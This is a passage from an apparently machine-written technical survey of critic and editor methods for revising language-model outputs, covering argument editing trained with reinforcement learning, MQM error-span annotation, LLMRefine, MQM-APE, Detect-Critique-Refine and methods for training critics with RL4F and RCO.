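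The study's alternative was to prompt a model again, asking it to make the reply "better align with morality". That request doesn't identify what was wrong, whereas an annotator who changes the edits can supply the missing idea. A difference in scores between the two methods would therefore reflect what the annotator knew as well as the form of the feedback.

The examples also show that the reply can differ from the edits when no program applies the script. The final edits for Kevin contain "a snack", but the reply has only "snack". The source for the toothpaste reply was "But I don't like minty toothpaste." The published edits delete "But" and replace "I don't" with "I will brush my teeth later", which would literally produce "I will brush my teeth later like minty toothpaste." The published scripts leave out some steps, so a missing deletion may explain this mismatch. Either way, the model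 wrote the reply after the edits, so a reader who approves the edits has not yet checked the reply.

### Edits that an author can accept one at a time

Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, work on arguments in online debates. An argument counts as inappropriate if it stirs up toxic emotions, doesn't take the issue or the other side seriously, or is too muddled to follow. They noticed that language models tend to make scattered changes that depend on one another and shift the meaning, whereas human editors usually group connected changes into one self-contained edit, which an author can accept or reject without damaging the sentence.

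They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's openly available 8-billion-parameter model, to propose edits in that style. Each edit pairs a span of the argument with its replacement. The model also gives the sentence number, which identifies the right passage when a phrase occurs twice, and picks a reason from a list of four, such as "Toxic Emotions". Llama is the critic, and the editor is a program that makes the replacements, ideally after the argument's author has chosen among them.

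No large collection of human edits to inappropriate arguments was available for Llama to copy. Instead, it wrote eight sets of edits for each argument, and training made the better-scoring sets more likely. An edit had to pass three tests to count as human-like:

- **Similarity.** A small model compares the meaning of the sentence before and after the edit. The threshold is set so that 99% of real human edits would pass.
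- **Fluency.** A classifier judges whether the edit, applied alone, makes the sentence less fluent. On held-out examples, 88% of the edits that it accepted were in fact acceptable.
- **Edit pattern.** A tiny language model looks only at the sequence of operations (keep, delete, add, substitute), without the words. It rejects sequences that are more unusual than 99% of those in human edits.

The human edits behind these tests came from Wikipedia, scientific papers and news articles, so "human-like" means similar to how people tidy up fairly sober prose. Someone editing a furious argument to make it calmer might reasonably cut much more.

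### Calculating the reward

The reward for a set of edits has two parts:

R = α × r_arg + (1 − α) × r_edit

The edit-level part, r_edit, is the share of proposed edits that pass all three tests. A program then applies only the passing edits, and r_arg is the appropriateness score that a separate classifier gives the resulting argument. If no edit passes, r_arg is 0. Ziegenbein and colleagues set α to 0.5.

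Take an invented argument:

> Only a fascist would want school uniforms. They dont stop bullying!!! My brother wore one and got bullied every day.

Suppose the model can propose three edits. Edit A replaces "Only a fascist would" with "I don't see why anyone would". Edit B replaces "dont stop bullying!!!" with "don't stop bullying." Edit C replaces the whole sentence about the brother with "Studies of uniforms have found mixed results." A and B pass the tests, but C fails the similarity test. The rewards below use made-up appropriateness scores.

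| Proposal | r_edit | r_arg | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2/3 | 0.70 | 0.683 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.70 | 0.850 |
| B alone | 1 | 0.20 | 0.600 |
| A and C | 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.550 |
| C alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best proposal removes the insult and leaves the brother alone, which is what an author would probably want. But a proposal that only fixes the punctuation scores higher than one that removes the insult and overreaches elsewhere, even though the punctuation fix leaves the word "fascist" in place. Any single edit that passes the tests scores at least 0.5, however minor it is.

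The balance depends on α. When α is 0.9, B alone would earn 0.28 and A with C would earn 0.59. Ziegenbein and colleagues say α mainly affects training speed in practice, but they used 0.5 in all their experiments.

### What the training changed

Ziegenbein and colleagues mainly compared Llama with models that rewrite the whole argument, using a diff program to extract edits from the rewrites. The rewriting models were trained for *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation* (2024), which took the view that a repair may need to add or remove content anywhere in the text. The test set had 225 inappropriate arguments.

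| System | Arguments made appropriate | Similarity to the original | Edits passing all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter, rewarded only for appropriateness | 72.0% | 0.191 | 11.4% |
| Rewriter, equal reward for similarity | 55.1% | 0.436 | 23.3% |
| Llama before training | 40.4% | 0.707 | 54.3% |
| Llama, full reward | 42.2% | 0.742 | 66.9% |
| Llama, no similarity test | 66.7% | 0.545 | 51.1% |
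| Llama, no fluency test | 76.0% | 0.406 | 33.3% |
| Llama, no pattern test | 43.1% | 0.745 | 70.9% |
| Llama, rewarded only for appropriateness | 89.8% | 0.326 | 31.6% |
| GPT-5, prompted only | 61.8% | 0.630 | 61.8% |

With the full reward, two thirds of Llama's edits passed the tests, up from just over half. Training had a small effect on the arguments, raising the number that became appropriate from 91 to 95 when the program applied every edit, and from 67 to 82 when it applied only the edits that passed. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, repaired more arguments than Llama under either count without special training. It also proposed more passing edits, 1,683 against 1,221, although a smaller share of its edits passed.

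In ablations that removed either the similarity test or the fluency test from the reward, Llama made many more arguments appropriate, but mostly through edits that an author couldn't safely accept one by one. The pattern test is harder to justify from these figures. Without it, a larger share of edits passed all three tests, including the pattern test, though the number of passing edits fell from 1,221 to 996.

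The similarity scores in the table come from BERTScore, a separate measure, but the appropriateness figures and pass rates come from the same classifiers that supplied Llama's reward, so some improvement on those is unsurprising. Human raters found a smaller improvement. Three native English speakers scored 200 edits from 1 to 5, and the trained model averaged 4.46 for human-likeness, against 4.42 for untrained Llama and 3.97 for the rewriter with equal rewards. Only the gain in fluency over untrained Llama, from 4.38 to 4.46, was statistically significant, and the raters agreed with one another only modestly.

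Some of the highest-rated edits have little to do with appropriateness. One changes "I AM an atheist" to "I am an atheist", and another, from untrained Llama, shortens "United States of America" to "United States". Edits aimed at toxic emotions passed the tests least often, at 68%, compared with 76% for edits to unclear reasoning. One of the trained model's worst edits kept the swear word in a sentence about bad things happening to kind people and made the sentence ungrammatical.

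### Small edits and the quality of the whole argument

After a single round of small edits, only 42.2% of the arguments were appropriate, so Ziegenbein and colleagues fed the revised arguments back into the model until the results levelled off. After 11 rounds, the share had risen to 66.2%. This was fairly close to the 72.0% of the strongest rewriter from 2024, but far below the 89.8% that Llama reached when it was rewarded only for appropriateness. The older rewriters used a different and weaker base model, so Llama's own figure is the better guide to how much the tests reduce appropriateness.

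Three human raters compared versions of 100 arguments for overall quality, and they ranked the version after 11 rounds of editing first 82% of the time. The version after one round came first 9% of the time, untrained Llama's 8% and the rewriter's 1%. The rewriter was again the one with equal rewards, so the study didn't compare the repeated edits with the rewriting that scored highest for appropriateness.

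Repeated editing reduced similarity to the original from 0.742 to 0.499 over the 11 rounds, because many small changes added up to a large one. The share of edits that passed all three tests fell to 37.5% in the last round, mainly because more of them damaged the fluency of the sentence. A single round from the version of Llama trained without the similarity test did at least as well on overall appropriateness (66.7%) and similarity (0.545). But when the program applied only edits that passed all three tests, repeated editing made 62.7% of the arguments appropriate, against 36.9% for that version.

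An author who wanted to review every change would also have far more to read. The first round produced about 5 passing edits per argument, and all 11 rounds together produced about 27. Later edits apply to text that earlier edits created, so the author can't always accept or reject each one independently. If the author rejects an edit from the second round, for example, the edits from the third round onwards may no longer fit.

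Even within one round, a writer can accept or reject five edits in 32 combinations, and the tests cover only some of them. The fluency test checks each edit alone, and the appropriateness classifier scores the argument with all the passing edits in place. Two edits that each work alone may clash, for example if one removes a claim and another softens a reply to that claim in the next sentence. Moving a point to another paragraph takes a deletion and an insertion, which are just as hard to separate. Ziegenbein and colleagues acknowledge that sentence-level edits may not repair an argument that needs reorganising, but say they saw no notable cases when they inspected the output.

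It also matters who judges the whole text. Annotators for *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation* preferred the more appropriate rewrites even when these were further from the original. The raters in both studies were reading other people's arguments and had no stake in what the writer meant. Ziegenbein and colleagues warn that repeated editing pushes arguments towards generic politeness, and that automatic use could suppress passionate or culturally specific ways of speaking. They recommend that the writer approve each suggestion, which is much easier after one round of editing than after 11.

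## Critics that mark error spans and labels

A critic can also point out errors and leave the repair to the editor. For each error, it gives a location, a category from a fixed list and a severity, as in "'always passes within a week': unsupported claim, major".

Marking and labelling error spans suits a critic that can recognise a bad sentence without knowing how to correct it. Training data is also plentiful, because translation researchers have for years paid professionals to mark errors this way.

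### The MQM scheme

Most of those annotations follow MQM, a scheme for marking translation errors that each user adapts. It came out of two European Union projects between 2012 and 2018. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) introduced the version that much later machine translation research uses. Annotators read the whole document, highlight each error and classify it as one of accuracy, fluency, terminology, style or locale (local conventions, such as date formats). A major error is a real mistake in meaning or grammar, a minor error is a smaller imperfection, and a neutral error is a matter of taste. Many versions of MQM also have a critical level, which Freitag and colleagues dropped because its definition often depends on the context.

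A formula then adds up the errors in each segment, typically a sentence:

| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Major | 5 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Minor, punctuation only | 0.1 |
| Neutral | 0 |
| Whole segment too garbled to mark | 25 |

"The worst food in the world are Portuguese" has one major and one minor error, so its penalty is 5 + 1 = 6. Annotators mark at most the five worst errors in a segment, so a segment's penalty cannot exceed 25.

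Freitag and colleagues tried penalties from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings of translation systems while still distinguishing between them. These penalties are less helpful to an editor, because five clumsy phrases add up to the same penalty as one reversed meaning, even though readers would want the reversed meaning fixed first.

The detailed marking was worth the effort, at least for comparing systems. At a 2020 translation competition, raters using an ordinary 0 to 100 scale had ranked one of three human translations into German last out of ten entries. Professionals using MQM ranked all three above every machine translation.

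Annotators don't always mark the same errors. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of MQM annotators of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, which is still higher than for plain scores. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, compared different groups' annotations of the same German translations. Two groups using MQM averaged 0.53 and 3.37 marked errors per segment, while two using a simpler scheme without categories averaged 0.45 and 1.00. A critic trained on such data will presumably learn how strict its annotators were as well as what an error looks like.

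### Missing content and faults without a single location

Translation annotators can mark even an omission as a span, because the missing words are still in the source text. The MQM guidelines in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) let them highlight the untranslated words there, and *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) reprints the same rule. Kocmi and colleagues instead provide a "[missing]" tag so that their scheme can also work for audio and video, but the tag doesn't show what is missing.

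Automatic critics may have neither option. *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026), a paper on finding MQM errors, includes a baseline prompt that requires the critic to copy every error exactly from the translation and forbids position numbers. A critic that follows this prompt can report an omission only by quoting correct words nearby.

When a chat assistant's reply leaves something out, there may be no source text where a critic can highlight the omission. Neither the question about the father's blood pressure tablets nor the reply mentions a pharmacist, so the critic has no span to mark for the missing advice to consult one.

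Other errors involve more than one part of a sentence. Kocmi and colleagues give a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" that uses the verb for entering data into a computer. The correct verb also needs a different auxiliary, at the other end of the sentence, so the annotator marked one mistake in two places. A formula that counts marks would penalise the mistake twice, and an editor that corrected only one of the marked places would write ungrammatical German.

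An error in a long document may involve two passages. For example, a translated lease might call the same person "the tenant" on page 1 and "the lessee" on page 9, though either word would be fine alone. Under the MQM guidelines, annotators should judge each phrase in the context of the document, which covers such errors in principle. But if the critic marks "lessee" as a terminology error, an editor working on page 9 can't tell from the mark which word it is inconsistent with.

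A reply that is cold throughout is even harder to mark. The critic could mark the whole reply, as MQM annotators do with a garbled segment, but the span would then add no information to the label.

### Finding an error and mending it

When an error does have a clear location, knowing that location can be enough for a model to correct it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and correcting errors separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, wrote for five kinds of puzzle, and labelled the first logical mistake in each. In one example, the model was sorting four words alphabetically, left out "hypochlorite" in the fourth step and included it again in the final answer.

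Five models then tried to find the first mistake. GPT-4 did best and was right 52.87% of the time. The task was clear even to human annotators without special expertise, who agreed almost perfectly on the four kinds of puzzle they checked.

For the second test, Tyen and colleagues supplied PaLM 2 with the correct location. It kept the steps before the mistake, rewrote the faulty step with more randomness until it came out different (or eight attempts had failed), and then finished the solution again. The model received no category, severity or reason. The comparison used locations picked at random:

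| Puzzle | Wrong answers corrected, true location | Wrong answers corrected, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
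| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Marking the true location of a mistake produced between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many corrections as marking a random location. It also made some correct answers wrong, because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the correct answer, as in the word-sorting example.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how accurate the drafts already are. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the shuffled objects task, a model starting at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%. By the same arithmetic, the break-even point is about 87%. Above that, this method of repair lowers accuracy even with a critic that never gets the location wrong.

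Real critics sometimes mislocate errors. In simulations, corrections did more good than harm on most puzzles once the critic found the right location 60–70% of the time, an accuracy GPT-4 did not reach. Tyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on four kinds of puzzle and tested it on the fifth. It beat the much larger PaLM 2 model on four of the five kinds, but its best score was only 37.67%.

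Those figures describe the models of 2023. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) repeated the exercise with students' solutions to maths problems and let the critic see the correct solution, but that was still not enough for it to spot the errors. *RefineBench* (2025) tested 34 models on a wider range of tasks. Most made no substantial progress over five turns when they had to find their own faults, although some, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did improve their answers to legal questions. Models have advanced considerably since, so the gap between their ability to find errors and their ability to fix them may now be narrower.

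*RefineBench* also has a guided version, in which the message lists the checklist items that the answer fails to satisfy. The list can include missing content, such as "advises talking to a pharmacist", which a span can't mark.

### Revising from marked spans: LLMRefine

Long before *RefineBench*, *LLMRefine* (Xu, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) used a loop in which a critic marks error spans and an editor revises the text. The team trained separate PaLM 2 critics for translation, long answers to questions, and summaries, using human annotations to teach them to list the location, type and severity of each error. The editor was another copy of PaLM 2 without special training.

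The table shows results on drafts in which the critic found an error. Higher scores are better throughout. The translation scores come from MetricX, an automatic quality measure, and the others come from ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the wording of a reference text.

| Message | Chinese to English | English to German | Long answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, unrevised | 66.1 | 77.0 | 17.6 | 25.2 |
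| A request to improve it | 67.7 | 77.1 | 19.2 | 25.5 |
| A verdict that it has errors | 67.6 | 77.9 | 21.6 | 26.0 |
| A quality score | 67.5 | 77.2 | 21.9 | 26.4 |
| Spans, types and severities | 68.8 | 78.6 | 26.1 | 28.1 |

The detailed feedback did best on every task. Professional translators preferred the German revisions based on error spans in 34% of cases and those based on a bare verdict in 18%, and were neutral about the rest. In a separate test on Chinese translations, telling the editor where the errors were, instead of only that the sentence had errors, raised the MetricX score by 0.7 points. Adding the error type and severity each brought a further gain.

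Leaving good drafts alone also helped. The critic found errors in only 465 of 2,037 German translations. When the editor got a general request to improve all 2,037, the average score fell from 83.1 to 78.9. The table shows no such fall for the 465, so the drop must have come from translations in which the critic had found no errors.

The critic's spans matched human annotations poorly. In German translations, human annotators had marked 28% of the characters that the critic marked, and the critic marked only 21% of the characters that humans had marked. Yet when Xu and colleagues replaced the critic's marks with human ones, the revisions gained only another 0.2 MetricX points in German and 0.3 in English. Perhaps the editor can still locate an error when the mark is slightly too long or too short. The editor also has access to the source sentence, so it may be finding many of the errors again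 itself.

Xu and colleagues repeated the loop for up to ten rounds. Because a revision may be worse than the draft, they accept each one with a probability:

p = min(1, exp[ (s(c) − s(y)) / (nT) ])

Here y is the current draft, c is the proposed revision, and s is a score calculated from the critic's marks. The program always accepts a revision that scores at least as well as the draft. It sometimes accepts a lower-scoring one, because that may lead to a better text later. This technique is called simulated annealing. The temperature T starts at 0.8 and falls by a tenth each round, and n is a constant.

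When n is 4 and the score drops by 1 for a minor error and by 5 for a major one, the program's chance of accepting a revision in the first round is 73% if the revision adds one minor error and 21% if it adds one major error. By the tenth round, these chances fall to 45% and 2%. After five rounds, human judges preferred its output to that of a program that accepted every revision (38% to 24%) and to that of one that accepted only improvements (31% to 22%).

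The same critic marks the errors and selects which revisions to keep, so if the editor introduces a kind of mistake that the critic tends to miss, no other part of the loop will catch it.

### Testing each mark by repairing it: MQM-APE

An editor can also help to check the critic. *MQM-APE* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), where APE stands for automatic post-editing, uses one model for three steps. The model first acts as the critic and marks the errors in a translation. It then acts as the editor and corrects each error separately in the original translation, using the error's span and category. For example, if the critic marks "Jerry" as a mistranslation in "Jerry went to the bookstore", the editor might change the name to "Mike". Finally, the model compares each edited version with the original twice, once in each order, in case the order affects its choice. It discards any error whose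 correction did not improve the translation.

Lu and colleagues tested this with eight open models. For every model, filtering raised the share of marked words that human annotators had also marked, but only by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points, and the best model reached just 21.4%. The filtered marks also gave better overall ratings of translations. Discarding marks at random made the ratings worse, so the improvement didn't come simply from having fewer marks.

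The method can remove a false alarm but can't find an error that the critic missed. It may also discard a real error that the model can't fix, because it can't distinguish a failed repair from an unnecessary one. And if the editor fixes two errors when it was told about one, the comparison can't isolate which repair helped. Lu and colleagues suspect that this happened with one of their translation models. The extra steps also require a fair amount of computation. On average, the model generated 47 tokens to mark the errors and another 109 to edit and compare.

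### Adding a reason and a fix: Detect, Critique, Refine

Wadhwa and colleagues also separate finding errors from fixing them, but their editor receives more information than a span and a label. Their Detect, Critique, Refine method corrects summaries that contain claims the source document doesn't support.

1. **Detect.** The detector is MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model that returns 1 for a sentence with an error and 0 for one without. If every sentence gets a 0, the summary stays as it is.
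2. **Critique.** A language model comments on each sentence with a 1, giving a reason, the faulty span and a suggested replacement.
3. **Refine.** Another model receives the document, the summary and all the comments together, with an instruction to change as little as possible. Seeing everything at once helps it to keep the summary coherent.

Wadhwa and colleagues trained two small Llama models for the second and third steps, with GPT-4 as the teacher. GPT-4 wrote each criticism as a structured object with four fields, which held the faulty span, the type of error, an explanation and a corrected span. It chose the type from a list of seven:

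- attaching a fact to the wrong person or thing
- presenting an opinion as a fact
- drawing a wrong inference
- changing the tense, or turning "may" into "must"
- adding information that isn't in the document
- contradicting the document
- subtly shifting the meaning

A template then turned the object into prose that gave the explanation, the span and the fix, in that order. The template left out the error type, so neither the trained critic nor the editor received that label as a separate item, though it could have helped GPT-4 think about the error.

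The tests compared the full method with three simpler ones on summaries of media interviews and of texts from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Each figure is the share of summaries that GPT-4 rated higher after revision than before.

| Method | Trained Llama 3, interviews | Trained Llama 3, UltraChat | GPT-4, interviews | GPT-4, UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction to fix errors | 11% | 6% | 13% | 6% |
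| Comments, no detector | 1% | 0% | 25% | 21% |
| Detector, then general instruction | 9% | 3% | 19% | 19% |
| Detector, comments, revision | 17% | 14% | 21% | 18% |

With Llama 3, the full method clearly performed best. Without the detector, the trained critic also had to classify whether a sentence was wrong, and it learned to output "no error" nearly every time.

When GPT-4 wrote the comments and revisions, the advantage over ordinary comments disappeared on this measure. On the interviews, GPT-4's ratings of factual accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose by 0.53 points with the full method and by 0.49 with comments alone. On UltraChat, they rose less with the full method (0.21) than with comments alone (0.28). None of these differences from ordinary comments was statistically significant.

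A separate detector helps a weak critic but can cause a strong one to miss errors. Human explanations of the errors in the interview summaries suggest why. GPT-4 working alone identified the same error as the human in 76% of the faulty sentences. When MiniCheck chose the sentences, that fell to 61%, because GPT-4 did not review sentences that MiniCheck had not flagged.

To see how much explanations and suggested fixes contributed, Wadhwa and colleagues trained a version of the Llama 3 critic that gave only the location of each error. With an untrained Llama 3 as the editor, accuracy ratings rose by 0.19 points on the interviews and 0.04 on UltraChat, compared with 0.39 and 0.19 when the critic wrote full comments. The critic gave explanations and fixes either together or not at all, so the test can't show which mattered more. Much of the gain might come from the editor merely copying the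 suggested words.

In a manual check of 50 summaries for each editor model, GPT-4 carried out 92% of the comments, the trained Llama 3 96%, and the trained Llama 2 69%.

The method depends on a detector as good as MiniCheck, and Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that such a detector may not exist for other faults, especially subjective ones. All seven error types concern something the summary states, so a summary that left out the main finding could pass every check.

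### Expert edits with fault categories

Bad style is a subjective fault. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, drew up seven categories of fault in fiction and creative non-fiction written by language models, including clichés and unnecessary exposition. They based the categories on professional writers' edits and found that the writers agreed about which habits were undesirable. Eighteen writers then used the categories to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, making 8,035 edits, or about 7.6 per paragraph. The study found that none of the three models wrote better than the others.

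Each edit includes the faulty words, a category and an expert's replacement. Chakrabarty and colleagues put example edits in prompts so that a model could find the weak spans in a new paragraph and then rewrite them. Experts liked the paragraphs edited by writers best, those edited by a model second best and the unedited ones least.

One example suggests why the writers kept their lead. A narrator and her father visit a Japanese restaurant where "the hum of conversation mingles with the clinking of chopsticks". The writer cut this phrase and said plainly that the two were having their father-daughter dinner, then added a little later that they had been coming for two years, since the narrator's mother died.

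A critic could reasonably have marked the chopsticks as a cliché, but the label contains nothing about a dead mother. The writer invented that detail, which is acceptable in fiction. An editor repairing a reply about medication shouldn't invent facts, but a vague label might lead it to fill the gap with one.

### What a fixed format costs

A critic that marks spans usually has to write its output in a fixed format, often JSON, which uses named fields that programs can read easily. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked whether requiring such formats makes language models reason worse. They tested small, cheap models of the time on several tasks, including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows the percentage of those problems that each model solved.

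| Model | Ordinary text | JSON, any fields | JSON, prescribed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

Prescribing the fields hurt three of the four models badly. Tam and colleagues argue that unreadable output was not the main cause. That fits GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose JSON was almost always valid on this test. But they also report that a program could not read 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers and 23% of Llama's, so part of those two models' drops may come from punctuation errors rather than worse reasoning.

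The order of the fields also matters. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked to join the last letters of words in JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON, it always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not influence the answer.

On tasks that only required choosing from a list, a strict format did not consistently hurt performance and sometimes improved it. Gemini got noticeably better at picking one of 49 diagnoses, perhaps because the format kept it from giving answers that weren't on the list. A critic's choice between "major" and "minor" resembles the diagnosis task, but working out that a sentence contradicts a document is closer to the maths.

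Scores dropped less with a later method that forces the output to match a given set of fields exactly. With GPT-4o mini, it lowered the GSM8K score from 94.6% to 91.7%, made little difference to a task about shuffled objects, and raised the score on the letter task from 83.1% to 86.1%. Another remedy is to have the model answer in prose and then convert the answer to JSON, which for most models gave nearly the same results as prose alone.

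Wadhwa and colleagues convert in the opposite direction, from JSON to prose. GPT-4 had to name the faulty span before explaining the error, but the conversion template reversed that order, so critics trained on the converted text explain the error first and then name the span. *Rubric-as-Experts* uses a baseline prompt that specifies JSON output with no explanation.

None of Tam and colleagues' tasks involved marking errors in a draft. The closest evidence comes from Tyen and colleagues, who asked GPT-4 to judge each step of a solution, either with a plain yes or no or after reasoning about it in writing. Written reasoning raised the share of mistakes GPT-4 located correctly from 65% to 91% on the shuffled objects task, but lowered it from 68% to 10% on logical deduction. They suspect that the more a critic writes, the more chances it has to find a mistake that isn't there.

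## Critics that write free-form comments

A comment in ordinary prose has no fixed fields, so a critic can put in whatever the editor might need to know. For the draft reply about the blood pressure tablets, it could write:

> The reply doesn't suggest that he ask his doctor or pharmacist about the dizziness before he restarts the tablets, and restarting without asking could be unsafe. If he has already asked, leave out this advice. The tablets may not be the cause, so don't promise that the dizziness will pass. He has a right to refuse treatment, so don't help the user bully him. Suggest asking what worries him most, or offering to go with him to the appointment.

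An edit script could insert the missing advice, but only in one wording and for one set of circumstances. The comment includes a reason for the advice, a condition under which the editor should drop it, and a note that the cause of the dizziness is unknown to the critic. It also describes a conflict between the father's health and his right to decide for himself, which isn't tied to specific words in the draft. It gives two ways to start the conversation, and the editor can pick whichever suits the rest of the reply.

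A free-form comment leaves the editor to work out where and how to make the changes. *RL4F* (Akyürek et al., 2023) gives an example from a set of plans for everyday tasks. A plan for riding the bus goes straight from locking the front door to riding the bus. The critic commented, "You have to be at the bus stop before you can ride it", which correctly identifies the missing step. The editor, GPT-3, inserted "walk to the bus stop" after the ride. Adding "before step 8" to the comment would have prevented the mistake.

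### Learning from written comments

Training usually starts with imitation. The critic sees a task x and a draft y, along with a comment m that someone has already written about that draft, and learns to make that comment more probable. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) uses the standard loss:

L = −Σ log p(m | x, y)

The sum runs over all the comments in the training set, and the loss falls as the critic gives them higher probabilities.

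The comments can come from people, a stronger model or a program. For one task, sorting words alphabetically, Akyürek and colleagues started with correctly sorted lists. A program left most of them intact, with the comment "The list is correctly sorted", and damaged the rest in one of five ways, with a matching comment such as "The word mug is missing." When GPT-3 revised its own sorted lists using comments from a critic trained on 40,000 of these examples, the share of test lists it got right fell from 63.7% to 38.9%. The program had introduced different kinds of mistakes from the ones GPT-3 makes.

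A more general weakness of imitation is that the critic learns what comments usually look like, but the loss doesn't measure whether they help anyone revise.

### Rewarding the revision

The second stage of training judges a comment by what the editor does with it:

J(C) = average of Q(x, E(x, y, m)), where m is drawn from C(x, y)

Q is a measure of quality, such as whether a maths answer is correct or how a judge rates a summary. During training, the critic writes several comments, and the editor revises the draft separately with each one. Reinforcement learning then makes the comments that led to better revisions more likely. Most methods also penalise the critic for moving too far from its earlier style.

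Because the editor E appears inside the formula, the best comment for one editor may be a poor one for another. Suppose comment A is "Too harsh, and some urgent advice is missing" and comment B is "Add that he should ask his pharmacist before restarting." A capable editor might fix both faults after reading A and score 0.9, but only 0.8 with B, which mentions just one of them. A weak editor might score 0.3 with A and 0.7 with B. The same training method would teach the critic to write A for the first editor and B for the second, although the draft and its faults haven't changed. (These scores are made up.)

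Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, used writing tasks to test this dependence. When they replaced a small critic with a larger one and kept the same editor, a judge model rated the comments as better, but the revisions hardly improved on average. The revisions improved substantially when they gave the same comments to a larger editor, which followed them more closely.

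### A small critic for a large editor

RL4F was an early method that trained a separate critic in both stages. The critic was T5-large (770 million parameters), and the editor was GPT-3, which is more than 200 times larger. Akyürek and colleagues left GPT-3 unchanged because outside researchers often can't retrain a commercial model.

The three tasks were revising plans, summaries and word lists. For plans and summaries, the reward was the revision's average score on three ROUGE measures of overlap with a reference text. For word lists, the edit distance between the revised list and the correct one was divided by the length of the longer list, and the reward was 1 minus the result. The summaries and the human comments on them came from Saunders and colleagues.

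| Source of the comment | Plans (ROUGE-L) | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Improve the answer." | 15.5 | 50.9 | 65.9% |
| Critic after imitation | 18.5 | 50.7 | 38.9% |
| Critic after both stages | 21.3 | 52.6 | 66.1% |
| Reference comments | 39.1 | 55.8 | 75.9% |

The second stage clearly improved the critic, and on word lists it reversed the decline that imitation had caused. Still, the trained critic closed only about a quarter of the gap between the fixed request "Improve the answer." and the reference comments for plans, about a third for summaries and almost none for word lists. A larger critic might have done better, because on plans the gain from the second stage grew with the critic's size, at least up to T5-large.

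ROUGE is also a crude reward for comments. A comment that leads to a sensible plan gets a lower reward if the plan's wording differs from the reference.

### Scoring comments by how often the revision wins

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge instead of word overlap. In its method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), the critic writes four comments on each draft. The model that wrote the draft then makes five revisions from each comment, and a judge compares each revision with the draft twice, once in each order. A win for the revision counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The comment's utility, u(m), is the average of the ten results.

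From these utilities, RCO calculates a target probability for each comment:

q(m) = p(m) × exp(u(m) / β) / Z

Here p(m) is the original critic's probability for the comment, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β controls how strongly utility matters. If β were 0.25, the formula would multiply the probability of a comment with a utility of 0.9 by about 7.4 times as much as that of a comment with a utility of 0.4. Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithm of the critic's probability and the logarithm of the target. Because the formula uses the size of each utility, the critic learns how much better one comment is than another, not just which is better.

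The training data had 8,000 drafts by four Llama models, split equally among dialogue, summaries, question answering, maths and code. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was the judge during training, and GPT-4 was the judge in the tests. Yu and colleagues also trained another critic for comparison, using the judge's preferences between comments without using any revisions. The table shows their results with a Llama 3 model as the critic. The editors were five Llama models, including a 70-billion-parameter one that wasn't used in training.

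| Critic | Utility × 100 | Quality of revision (1–10) | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, draft unrevised | – | 5.25 | 42.1% | 17.1% |
| None, editor revises without a comment | 72.6 | 5.97 | 54.4% | 22.9% |
| 8B, untrained | 75.8 | 6.33 | 58.1% | 25.4% |
| 8B, trained on preferred comments | 72.9 | 6.07 | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| 8B, RCO | 84.3 | 6.62 | 71.0% | 32.3% |
| 70B, untrained | 82.2 | 6.44 | 76.1% | 36.9% |

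RCO made the small critic much more useful, and GPT-4 rated revisions produced with it above those produced with the untrained 70B critic. The 70B critic was still better on the two sets of maths problems, where answers can be checked.

Human raters used 200 drafts to compare critics trained in the two ways. They preferred RCO's comments 38% of the time and the rival critic's 29.5%, with the rest tied. RCO's lead was wider for the resulting revisions, at 47.5% to 27%. So the comments people prefer aren't necessarily the ones that help an editor most, and training a critic on preferences between comments may not teach it to write the most helpful ones.

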